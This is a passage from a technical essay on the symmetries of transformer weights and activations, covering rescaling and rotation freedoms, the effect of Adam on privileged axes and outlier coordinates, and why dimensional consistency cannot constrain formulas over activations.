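GELU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. It multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, but GELU(2) is 1.95, which is more than twice GELU(1), 0.84. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that for GELU and similar smooth functions, f(αz) = αf(z) holds for every z only if α is 1. If GELU replaces the ReLU, the units can therefore still be reordered without changing the network's output, but they can no longer be rescaled. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026)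 lists the weight matrices in a transformer that can exchange scale while leaving the output exactly the same, and likewise includes the two around a ReLU but not the two around a GELU.

Many current language models use gated units, which are partly linear. In the common SwiGLU design, each unit computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a linear part u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is another smooth relative of the ReLU. Multiplying the weights of u by any nonzero number multiplies the activation by the same number, and the next matrix can divide it out. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the factor can even be negative. But the gate can't be rescaled, because SiLU(g) isn't proportional to g. Doubling g from 1 to 2, for example, raises SiLU(g) from 0.73 to 1.76, which is more than double.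 *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU layer has as many free scales as a ReLU layer of the same width, although they belong to different weights. Recorded values of g therefore have a fixed scale, while u and the activation of the same unit have a free one.

Gated units can be reordered as long as the weights of g and u move together. They can't be rotated, because SiLU and the multiplication by u both act on each coordinate separately (Bento and Seabra, 2026, *Gauge Quant*).

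### Queries, keys and values

An attention block consists of several heads, each of which multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant, gives a score. The softmax function divides e^s for each score s by the sum of all these terms, which gives weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix.

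The values in attention are in a linear bottleneck, because averaging is linear. If every value is multiplied by the same invertible matrix, the output matrix can undo the change. Adding the same vector b to every value also works if the layers have biases. The attention weights add up to 1, so the average shifts by b, and the output bias can cancel the effect.

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. If an invertible matrix A multiplies every query, the inverse of its transpose (A with its rows and columns exchanged) can multiply every key, and all the scores stay the same:

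$$(Aq)\cdot\left((A^{-1})^{\top}k\right) = q\cdot k.$$

With the matrix A from the earlier example, the query (1, 2) becomes (4, 3) and the key (3, 1) becomes (2, −1). Their dot product is 5 before and after. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations for queries and keys, because it multiplies both by the same matrix. If the keys are instead multiplied by the inverse transpose of the queries' matrix, that matrix can be any invertible one.

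This freedom makes the angle between two queries meaningless. The queries (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, but A turns them into (4, 3) and (3, 1), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no fixed way of measuring angles or lengths gives the same results under all these changes. This reparameterization doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't an objection to measuring angles there. Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about activations has to specify where in the network they come from.

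Keys can also be shifted by a common vector b, if they have a bias. This adds q · b to all the scores of a given query q, which multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Queries can't be shifted, because adding b to a query changes each score by b · k, which differs between tokens.

Many current models encode the order of tokens with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of the freedom in queries and keys. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate in each plane. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) proves that for almost all weights, the only linear changes to queries and keys that preserve the output are those that rotate and rescale within each plane.

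These changes work because each plane's contribution to the score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the query and halving the key leaves the product of the lengths the same, and turning both through the same extra angle leaves the angle between them the same. An uneven stretch would cancel out only when the query and key are at the same position, because at different positions RoPE turns them through different angles and the two stretches no longer match.

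For a head with 128 coordinates, RoPE reduces the number of entries in the matrix that can be freely chosen from 16,384 to 128. Shifting the keys also changes the network's output under RoPE, because the amount the shift adds to a score depends on the distance between the tokens. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so it doesn't restrict the matrix that can be applied to them. Tran and colleagues also show that an older method, sinusoidal encoding, doesn't restrict any of the matrices, because it only adds a vector to the input of the attention block.

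### Rotating the residual stream

All the blocks in a transformer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so any change of coordinates has to be the same at every layer. Multiplying the stream by a matrix A requires multiplying the tokens' starting vectors and every block's output weights and biases by A. Every matrix that takes its input from the stream then has to be multiplied by A⁻¹ to undo the change, including the last one, which produces the scores for the next token. Any invertible A would work if these matrices received the stream directly, but they receive a normalized copy.

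The root mean square of a vector is its length divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. A rotation Q leaves every length the same, so without the gains,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

Here "rotation" includes reflections, and such a Q is called an orthogonal matrix. For example, a rotation can turn (1, 1, 7, 7), which has length 10, into (10, 0, 0, 0), which RMSNorm then turns into (2, 0, 0, 0). Applying RMSNorm first gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4), which the same rotation also turns into (2, 0, 0, 0). An uneven stretch doesn't work because it changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so each token would need a different correction.

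In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) extend this to a proof for the whole transformer by following a rotated vector from the first layer to the last. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called a gain. After a rotation, each gain would multiply a mixture of the original coordinates instead of the one it was learned for, so the proof first moves the gains into the next weight matrix. For a normalized vector u, gains of 2 and 1 followed by weights of 3 and 5 give 3 × 2u₁ + 5 × u₂, and so do gains of 1 followed by weights of 6 and 5.

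A model with all its gains set to 1 is still an ordinary RMSNorm transformer, so every rotation of the stream is allowed. But some models use the same matrix for the starting vectors and the final scores. Those models have to use a separate matrix for each, because only the final scores need the last gains.

### What survives if the gains stay in place

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which rotations are possible without moving the gains. For gains of 2 and 1 and a rotation of 45 degrees, the rotated network would need the matrix

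$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

in place of the gains. A list of gains has one number per coordinate and can't store the entries of 0.5. The only rotations left are signed reorderings, in which each coordinate can move to another position, along with its gain, and can change sign.

The proof requires that no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization layer. If two did, rotations that mix only those two would also leave the output the same. Sweeney checked five public models and found no such pair.

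Sweeney's result doesn't contradict the freedom to rotate, since one can move the gains before rotating. The result matters to researchers who study individual coordinates, because a general rotation mixes each coordinate with many others. Even signed reorderings make the names of coordinates arbitrary. As Sweeney puts it, coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function.

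### LayerNorm, scale and shifts

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). If a rotation moved this direction, LayerNorm would remove a different component. So once its gains and biases are folded into the next matrix, LayerNorm allows only rotations that keep the all-ones axis in place.

If the gains stay where they are, Sweeney finds that the only changes left are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. Flipping the sign of just one coordinate fails because it changes the mean. For example, LayerNorm turns (1, 1, 7, 7) into (−1, −1, 1, 1). Flipping the sign of the first input lowers the mean from 4 to 3.5, so LayerNorm gives about (−1.26, −0.70, 0.98, 0.98) instead of the required (1, −1, 1, 1). Flipping every sign works if the biases flip too, because the mean then also changes sign.

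With LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream also has no effect on any later layer, even if the number differs from token to token. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models. They change the starting vectors and the output weights so that the stream always has a mean of zero and LayerNorm's mean subtraction does nothing. They also move LayerNorm's gains and biases into the next matrix. The converted model gives the same outputs and allows every rotation of the stream.

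With both kinds of normalization, the overall scale of the stream can change without affecting the network's output, and no later weights have to be adjusted to compensate. If the starting vectors and all the output weights and biases double, the stream doubles but its normalized copies stay the same.

This is only approximate because RMSNorm adds a small constant ε to the mean square in the denominator. If ε is 0.00001 and the mean square is 25, ε has almost no effect. Shrinking the stream by a factor of 1,000 reduces the mean square to 0.000025, and ε then makes the normalized vector about 15 percent too short.

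The residual stream can't be shifted without changing the network's output, except along the all-ones direction under LayerNorm. Under RMSNorm, (1, 0) and (2, 0) normalize to the same vector, so the next block adds the same vector to both. Adding (0, 1) to each gives (1, 1) and (2, 1), which normalize to different vectors. The shift can't be removed before normalization because no weights act between the stream and the normalization.

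### Logits and probabilities

Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that number can differ from one position in the text to the next. Adding the same vector to every row of the last matrix produces such a shift.

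Adding the same constant to every logit is the only change to the logits that leaves the probabilities the same. Doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and reordering the logits would assign one word's probability to another. The probabilities themselves can't change at all, because they are the network's output.

### The allowed transformations by place

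| Place | Allowed transformations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear maps | Any invertible matrix, and a shift if both maps have biases | The second map can include the inverse |
| ReLU units | Reordering, and a positive factor for each unit | ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for positive α |
| tanh units | Reordering, and a sign for each unit | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| GELU units | Reordering | Only a factor of 1 passes through GELU |
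| SwiGLU units | Reordering, and any nonzero factor for each unit | The activation is proportional to u |
| Values | Any invertible matrix for each head, and a shift if there are biases | Averaging is linear and the weights add up to 1 |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix on the queries with its inverse transpose on the keys, and a common shift of the keys if they have a bias | Only differences between a query's scores matter |
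| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a rescaling in each plane, with the inverse rescaling for the keys | Other matrices don't cancel at every distance |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation, and one overall positive factor (almost exactly) | Rotations preserve length |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations that keep the all-ones axis, one overall positive factor (almost exactly), and the same number added to every coordinate | LayerNorm removes the all-ones direction |
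| Logits | The same number added to every logit | Softmax cancels it |
| Probabilities | None | They are the output |

Some of these rows match the types of scale that Stevens described. A ReLU activation is on a ratio scale, like a length, but each neuron has its own unit of measurement. A probability is on an absolute scale, like a count. In all of Stevens's types, each value can be converted on its own, as from metres to centimetres. A coordinate of the residual stream doesn't fit any of them, because its value after a rotation also depends on the other coordinates.

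The table lists the allowed changes at each place separately, but they can all be combined. Reordering whole heads also leaves the output the same, because the block adds up their outputs. Kim notes that in models where several query heads share a key head and a value head, the whole group has to share a single rescaling.

### Tests on real models

Sweeney randomly reordered the coordinates of seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, and also flipped signs at random in the models that don't use LayerNorm. No logit changed by more than 0.000128, and Sweeney attributes these changes to rounding errors. Changes that break the rules had a much larger effect. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a logit by as much as 105.8. Sweeney also added output biases to a small Llama-style model. Changing the rest of the stream but not these biases changed a logit by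 10.1.

The signs also matter for anything attached to the model. Sweeney applied a signed reordering to a model whose LoRA adapter classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5 percent accuracy. Transforming the adapter in the same way gave 94.4 percent, but reordering it without the signs gave 52.3 percent, about the same as the model without any adapter.

Engineers use general rotations to compress models. Quantization saves memory by rounding numbers to a coarse grid, but a few very large activations make the grid too coarse for the rest. A rotation can spread these large values over many coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the residual stream this way, after moving the gains into the neighbouring weights.

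Bento and Seabra instead learn rotations for the values and for the units of the gated layers. With 4-bit weights, a small Qwen model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without them, after the same amount of extra training. At full precision, the perplexity was 9.56 in both cases, as expected if rotations leave the outputs the same. The rotation of the values is merged into the weights. No change of weights can produce the rotation in the gated layers, so it has to remain as an extra multiplication, which makes these layers 3 to 5 percent slower.

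Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that its axes follow the directions in which the activations vary most, which leaves the output the same. They then delete the axes with the least variation, which does change the output. They removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B this way and kept 99 percent of its performance on tasks given without examples.

Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, apply the idea to training with an algorithm that calculates each update in rotated coordinates. It trains language models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, a standard method. They hypothesize that the rotational freedom of the residual stream explains part of the gain.

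Compression tools use these transformations, so a published model may have different internal coordinates from the model its developers trained. This can change the results of methods that rely on those coordinates. Kim rescaled the queries and keys of a sentiment classifier in opposite directions, which left its predictions the same. Kim then removed 22 attention heads from both the original and the rescaled model, choosing them by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the error depends on each weight. The two selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model had an accuracy of 94.84 percent and the other 50.92 percent, about the same as guessing.

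## Does training settle the scale or the axes?

Many sets of weights compute the same function, but training produces only one of them, and it may favour some over others. If training or the architecture makes certain axes statistically or functionally special, those axes form a privileged basis. A ReLU layer has one by design, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The architecture gives the residual stream little or no privileged basis, since rotating the stream can leave the outputs the same. Training often gives the stream a few unusual coordinates, but most of the information it carries seems to lie in directions unrelated to the axes.

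### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

If training treated all axes alike, a strong signal in the stream would spread over many coordinates. In a stream of d coordinates, each would typically receive about 1/√d of the signal's size, or 3 percent for d = 1,280. But Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

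The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a vector with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

$$K = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so it is very sensitive to a few large values. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all 1,280 coordinates, about 0.56 to each, and the kurtosis returns to roughly 3.

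If a stream has no special axes, the kurtosis of its coordinates should be about 3, because the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space, or of a sum of such directions, look like independent draws from a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in their model, and almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the activations. A high value shows that the axes are special, but they could also be special when the value is 3, since signals aligned with them could happen to follow a normal distribution.

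The researchers first tested whether LayerNorm caused the heavy tails, since its mean subtraction and separate gain for each coordinate depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, so it works the same way in any rotated basis. The new model performed just as well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

Elhage and colleagues found evidence against another possible cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a large number to a small one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large signals in their own coordinates. But randomly rotating the trained RMSNorm model hardly changed its loss (prediction error).

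Elhage and colleagues also trained two models with fixed random rotations at every point where a block reads from the stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time. Both reached nearly the same loss as the ordinary model, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work well. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both models. However, the vectors that the blocks received after the rotation had heavy tails again in the model with one shared rotation, and only slight tails in the model with separate rotations. The outliers therefore depend on the axes in which the blocks compute, and they grow large only if the blocks share those axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the training algorithm, Adam, was the cause, but did not test this.

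### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, a weight with a small gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient.

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, study a simplified version of Adam without the running averages, in which every weight moves by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient. Suppose a model has two weights with gradients 10 and 1, and the fixed amount and gradient descent's learning rate are both 0.01. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the gradient (10, 1) into about (6.4, 7.8). The table shows each method's steps, with those from the rotated axes converted back to the original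 ones.

| Method | Step in the original axes | Step in the rotated axes, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.1, −0.01) | (−0.1, −0.01) |
| Simplified Adam | (−0.01, −0.01) | (−0.014, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step with or without the rotation, a property called rotational equivariance. Simplified Adam moves both weights equally in the original axes, but only the first after the rotation. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that full Adam has the same problem because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering the weights or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem. According to Sweeney, an RMSNorm model still allows these same changes when its gains stay in place.

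Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. The two networks in each pair computed the same function at the start, but Singh had rotated the queries and keys of each head in one of them. Both networks then trained on the same data in the same order. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they stayed the same up to rounding errors. With Adam, they differed after the first step by about 10,000 times as much as two networks whose weights started 10⁻⁷ apart. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 percent. A version of Adam with one shared scale for all the weights behaved like SGD, so the axes matter because Adam uses a separate scale for each weight.

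These experiments show that Adam depends on the axes. Training the same model with Adam and with SGD tests whether Adam also produces outliers. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, develops outlier coordinates and a kurtosis above 100. With SGD and momentum (a running average of past gradients), the kurtosis stays near 3 throughout training, even though the model reaches the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a model of this size. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps, so the same test on a large model would take a great deal of compute. It is still unclear how Adam's scaling builds up the outliers step by step.

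The choice of axes can also affect what a network learns. DePavia and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is bent. The network learned a bent boundary with Adam and a straight one with gradient descent. After they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, the network trained with Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than the one from gradient descent.

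### Reading meaning from single coordinates

Some researchers argue that ordinary coordinates carry meaning, not just outliers. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every coordinate of the final vector in four language models with its sign, +1 or −1. This preserved 56 to 94 percent of top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the right token is among the five with the highest scores. Randomly shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced top-5 accuracy to zero.

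They also used signs to detect 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions. For each concept, they took about 50 example words and found the coordinates whose signs differed most between these words and the rest of the vocabulary. They scored any word by how many of these coordinates had the expected sign. A word belonging to the concept outscored a random other word more than 99 percent of the time. Flipping a concept's signs while the model was running lowered the scores of the concept's words.

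Signs can preserve much of a vector's direction in any basis. A random rotation makes a vector's coordinates approximately normally distributed, and the angle between a vector with normally distributed coordinates and its list of signs is about 37 degrees. In the example with one coordinate of 20, the angle is about 45 degrees before rotation, so the signs would follow the vector more closely after a random rotation. Showing that the original axes are special would require repeating the tests in randomly rotated axes. In *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the work, Nalagatla used untrained networks and shuffled signs as controls, but neither shows whether the original axes are special. Nalagatla doesn't claim that they are the only suitable axes or the best ones.

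Other results suggest that the meaning isn't in single coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues had to flip the signs of more than about 200 to 500 coordinates before they saw an effect. A pattern spread over that many coordinates is a direction that doesn't lie along any single axis. The coordinates that represent a concept also change from layer to layer. In the earlier version, the sets of coordinates for layers further apart overlapped by only 4 percent, about what would be expected by chance.

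### Models that differ by a rotation

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that two models trained in the same way differ by something closer to a random rotation than to the reordering and sign flips one might expect if individual coordinates had a fixed meaning. The study used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters and 512 coordinates in its stream, each trained from a different random seed, which set the initial weights. McCann also trained several copies of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters and 64 coordinates to keep track of nested brackets.

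To compare two models, McCann ran the same text through both and recorded their activations in two matrices, A and B, with one row per token. An orthogonal Procrustes fit then finds the rotation R that brings AR closest to B. The resulting rotations were far from leaving the axes in place. The distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix I, which changes nothing, satisfies

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

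where the left side is the sum of the squared differences between their entries and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr(R) is close to zero, which predicts a distance of √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for Pythia-70m. The average was 31.99.

Reordering the coordinates alone could give the same distance, so McCann also compared each rotation with the nearest reordering. The distance fell only about 7 percent, to 29.6, as expected for a random matrix. The rotations' eigenvalues, which describe the angles of rotation, also followed the pattern of random rotations.

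McCann then tested whether the rotation let a sparse autoencoder trained on one model work on another. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. McCann measured its success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m scored between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others, depending on the layer, and between 0.85 and 0.99 after the rotation.

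These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 in the small bracket model. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the same features in them. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. One rotation therefore recovers a good part of the correspondence between features, but much of it remains unexplained.

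McCann also found that the axes can drift during a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, the stream at the middle layer turned by a distance of 16.81, equivalent to turning every direction by about 44 degrees. This result comes from only one pair of checkpoints, and all the models in the study are small. McCann names models with more than 10 billion parameters as the main untested case.

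### Where concepts lie

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, reached a similar result with models of 125 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The "axis" in the title is the direction from which the model's last matrix reads its answer, not a coordinate axis. The outputs of the attention blocks were at angles of 75 to 96 degrees to the final answer in every layer, so they contributed little to it directly. The outputs of the feedforward blocks turned towards the answer only in the last four layers.

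Oskin then compared two models trained from different seeds, after aligning the directions used to read out their answers. The two models' concept directions were on average 89.7 degrees apart, compared with 91.4 degrees for random directions and about 20 degrees for repeated measurements within one model. The task therefore seems to fix where the answer goes but not the axes used for the intermediate concepts. Those axes also turned about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, which may help explain why the sign patterns of concepts change with depth.

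Oskin chose the axes before training, and the network could evidently work in them. An extra term in the loss favored uncorrelated activations in the early layers along a randomly chosen set of axes. Seven of eight training runs succeeded, compared with five of nine for ordinary training, although the models with the extra term also had a fixed rotation built into the middle of the network. Perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5, and accuracy on a grammar test fell from 80.5 to 79.6 percent.

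Guda suggests that a direction can be privileged without being a fixed coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) and an essay about it use the direction of the token the model is about to predict as the reference, so the reference changes with each prediction. This direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the strongest axes, those along which activations varied most. Random directions in several thousand dimensions are usually within about two degrees of perpendicular, so the angle alone is not surprising. But scrambling the activations along the few strongest axes, excluding the prediction direction, changed the output at token 1.17 on average, while scrambling them along 12 random directions didn't change it until about token 23. Part of this gap is expected, because activations vary much more along the strongest axes than along random ones.

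Guda argues that a privileged direction should at least be statistically different from the rest. Outlier coordinates meet that requirement. Guda's directions also seem to matter for the model's behavior, but rotating the residual stream rotates them too, so they don't give any coordinate a fixed meaning.

### Why outliers and arbitrary directions can coexist

Kurtosis can be high even if most of the axes aren't special. In the example with a single coordinate of 20, any rotation of the other 1,279 coordinates among themselves leaves the kurtosis at about 74. The test detects the outlier but gives almost no information about the directions in the remaining 1,279 dimensions. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the 20 to 60 outliers made up at most 5 percent of the coordinates.

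McCann's results are also consistent with a few special axes. If three outlier coordinates in one model matched three in another and everything else differed by a random rotation, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about 0.1. The combined evidence therefore favours a stream with a few unusual coordinates and many features spread across the rest, though it would be more convincing if someone had measured both in the same large model.

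The outlier coordinates are the easiest to find, but they may not be the most informative for fitting formulas. A formula for a concept may need a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates, and that direction may differ in another copy of the model.

### What training does to the scale

Training can favour a particular scale even where rescaling leaves the output the same. Weight decay, a common method, does this by adding a penalty that, in its simplest form, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a ReLU unit has no bias, one incoming weight of 8 and one outgoing weight of 2, so the squares add up to 68. Halving the first weight and doubling the second makes both 4, which leaves the output the same but reduces the sum to 32, the lowest value rescaling can reach. Singh notes that rotation doesn't change the penalty, so it favours no set of axes.

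With both weights at 4, a positive input of 1 gives an activation of 4. If the task required an output four times as large, weight decay would favour weights of 8, and the same input would give an activation of 8. Weight decay can therefore settle the scale, but the result depends on how strongly the unit has to affect the output.

### Why a privileged axis is not a unit

A researcher can use a privileged axis to decide which number to read, but not to set the unit for that number. Suppose coordinate 412 of a stream is an outlier with a value of 20. Doubling the whole stream raises the value to 40 and leaves the output almost unchanged. The kurtosis used to identify the axis also stays the same at every scale, because it divides by the standard deviation.

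Even a coordinate's sign can be arbitrary. In an RMSNorm model, an engineer can flip the sign, so that a value of 20 becomes −20, and adjust the weights to match. Adam would train both versions the same way. A statement such as "coordinate 412 is positive for animals" would then be true of only one version.

Knowing the axes is not enough to determine which coordinates can meaningfully be added. On a map, the axes point east and north, and both distances are in metres, so we can add their squares to find the distance between two towns. A chart of temperature against time has equally clear axes, but adding degrees to hours is meaningless because the units differ. The coordinates of a residual stream, including the outliers, have no units.

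## Why does nothing like dimensional consistency filter formulas over activations?

A physicist can reject a formula that adds a length to a time because physical units are arbitrary, and the formula would stop holding if someone changed one of them. This test works because physicists know which quantities are lengths, and a change from metres to feet converts every length by the same factor. An engineer can rescale many activations just as freely, but there is no list of which activations must be rescaled together, and a network's weights can compensate for whatever scale each activation has. No similar test therefore works on formulas over activations.

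### Quantities that change together

If we ignore units, 3 metres plus 4 seconds is 7, and so is 5 metres plus 2 seconds. With the distances in centimetres, the sums become 304 and 502, so whether they are equal depends on the unit. If all four numbers were lengths in metres, both sums would become 700 in centimetres and remain equal. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and only the labels "length" and "time" distinguish a legitimate sum from a meaningless one.

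These labels come from physical operations. *On the Relationship of the Psychological and the Physical in Psychophysics* (Narens and Mausfeld, 1992) describes how we compare two rods by laying them side by side and add them by laying them end to end. Even this involves a convention, because we could instead combine two rods by making them the short sides of a right-angled triangle and taking the third side as the result. Rods of 3 and 4 metres would then give a rod of 5 metres, and the quantity that adds up would be the square of the usual length, since 9 + 16 = 25. Physicists could rewrite all their laws in terms of this squared length, but they would have to change every length at once, so all lengths would still be the same kind of quantity.

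We can't directly compare the sizes of two ReLU activations, and we can rescale either one without the other, so each has its own unit of measurement.

### Assigning units anyway

Suppose a researcher assigns units to a network anyway. In the small ReLU layer whose activation was 3.7, let the inputs be 1 metre and 2 seconds and the activation 3.7 kilograms. The weights must then be 0.5 kilograms per metre and 1.5 kilograms per second, and the bias 0.2 kilograms. Every term in the sum is in kilograms, as dimensional consistency requires. The total is 0.5 + 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.7 kilograms, and the ReLU leaves both the value and the unit unchanged.

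Any other choice of units would have worked equally well. If input j has the unit X_j and output i has the unit Y_i, then

$$[w_{ij}] = \frac{Y_i}{X_j}, \qquad [b_i] = Y_i, \qquad [w_{ij}x_j] = \frac{Y_i}{X_j}\,X_j = Y_i .$$

Changing an activation's unit from kilograms to grams multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by 1,000 and divides the outgoing weights by 1,000. This is the same reparameterization that rescales a ReLU neuron. A linear or ReLU layer is dimensionally consistent under every assignment of units, so checking for consistency rules nothing out.

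The weights act as free constants with units, and such constants can make almost any wrong formula dimensionally consistent, even in physics. Physicists limit this problem by using few such constants and reusing them. For example, the same value of G applies to every pair of masses in the universe. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 2,000 units to choose and a million weights that can be adjusted to fit the choice.

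A researcher could restore the filter by requiring every constant to be a pure number. The filter would then reject 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.2 whenever x₁ and x₂ had different units, even though the network computes exactly this expression before the ReLU.

Some nonlinearities do restrict the units. The exponential in softmax and the tanh function accept only pure numbers. GELU multiplies z by a probability that depends on z, so both z and the activation must be pure numbers. A GELU layer therefore has only one possible assignment of units, but that assignment permits every sum because pure numbers can always be added. In SwiGLU, the gate g must be a pure number, while the linear part u can have any unit.

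Dimensional consistency can't rule out any sum of two coordinates in the residual stream, because rotations can mix any two of them. A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, replaces h₁ with a combination such as (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which makes sense only if h₁ and h₂ have the same unit, so all the coordinates must share one unit. Dimensional consistency could still reject h₁ + h₂², but a shared unit restricts formulas little in so large a vector. By the Buckingham pi theorem, a law that relates an output to 4,096 coordinates with a single dimension still involves 4,096 dimensionless groups, only one fewer than the number of quantities. The blocks also read a normalized copy of the stream, whose coordinates are pure numbers, so even h₁ + h₂² is dimensionally consistent there.

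### Which laws a scale permits

Psychologists faced a related problem when relating the intensity of a light or sound to the strength of the sensation it causes, because sensations have no agreed unit either. In *On the Possible Psychophysical Laws* (1959), R. Duncan Luce asked how far the types of scale alone determine such a law. He proposed a principle, quoted by Falmagne and Narens in *Scales and Meaningfulness of Quantitative Laws* (1983), that a permitted change in the scale of an input must lead only to a permitted change in the scale of the output, and must leave the mathematical form of the law the same apart from its parameters.

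For two ratio scales, this is enough to determine the law almost completely. Suppose a sensation u depends on an intensity x. Multiplying x by r, as a change of unit would, must multiply u by some factor R(r) that doesn't depend on x:

$$u(rx) = R(r)\,u(x).$$

The mathematician Aczél (1998), in *What to do until (and when) the functional equationist arrives*, gives a short proof of what follows. Setting x = 1 gives u(r) = aR(r), where a = u(1). Putting this back into the equation and cancelling a leaves

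$$R(rx) = R(r)\,R(x).$$

If we write g(s) = log R(eˢ), the equation becomes g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t), and the only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, g(s) = cs. So R(r) = rᶜ, and

$$u(x) = a\,x^{c}.$$

Only a power law is possible. If doubling the intensity always makes the sensation 1.5 times as strong, quadrupling the intensity must make it 2.25 times as strong, and the exponent c is about 0.58.

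Aczél's proof also covers several inputs whose units can change independently. The law must then be a product of powers,

$$u = a\,x_1^{c_1}x_2^{c_2}\cdots x_n^{c_n},$$

and no sum is possible. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) show why: both add up to 4, but doubling the unit-free number for the first input alone turns the sums into 5 and 6.

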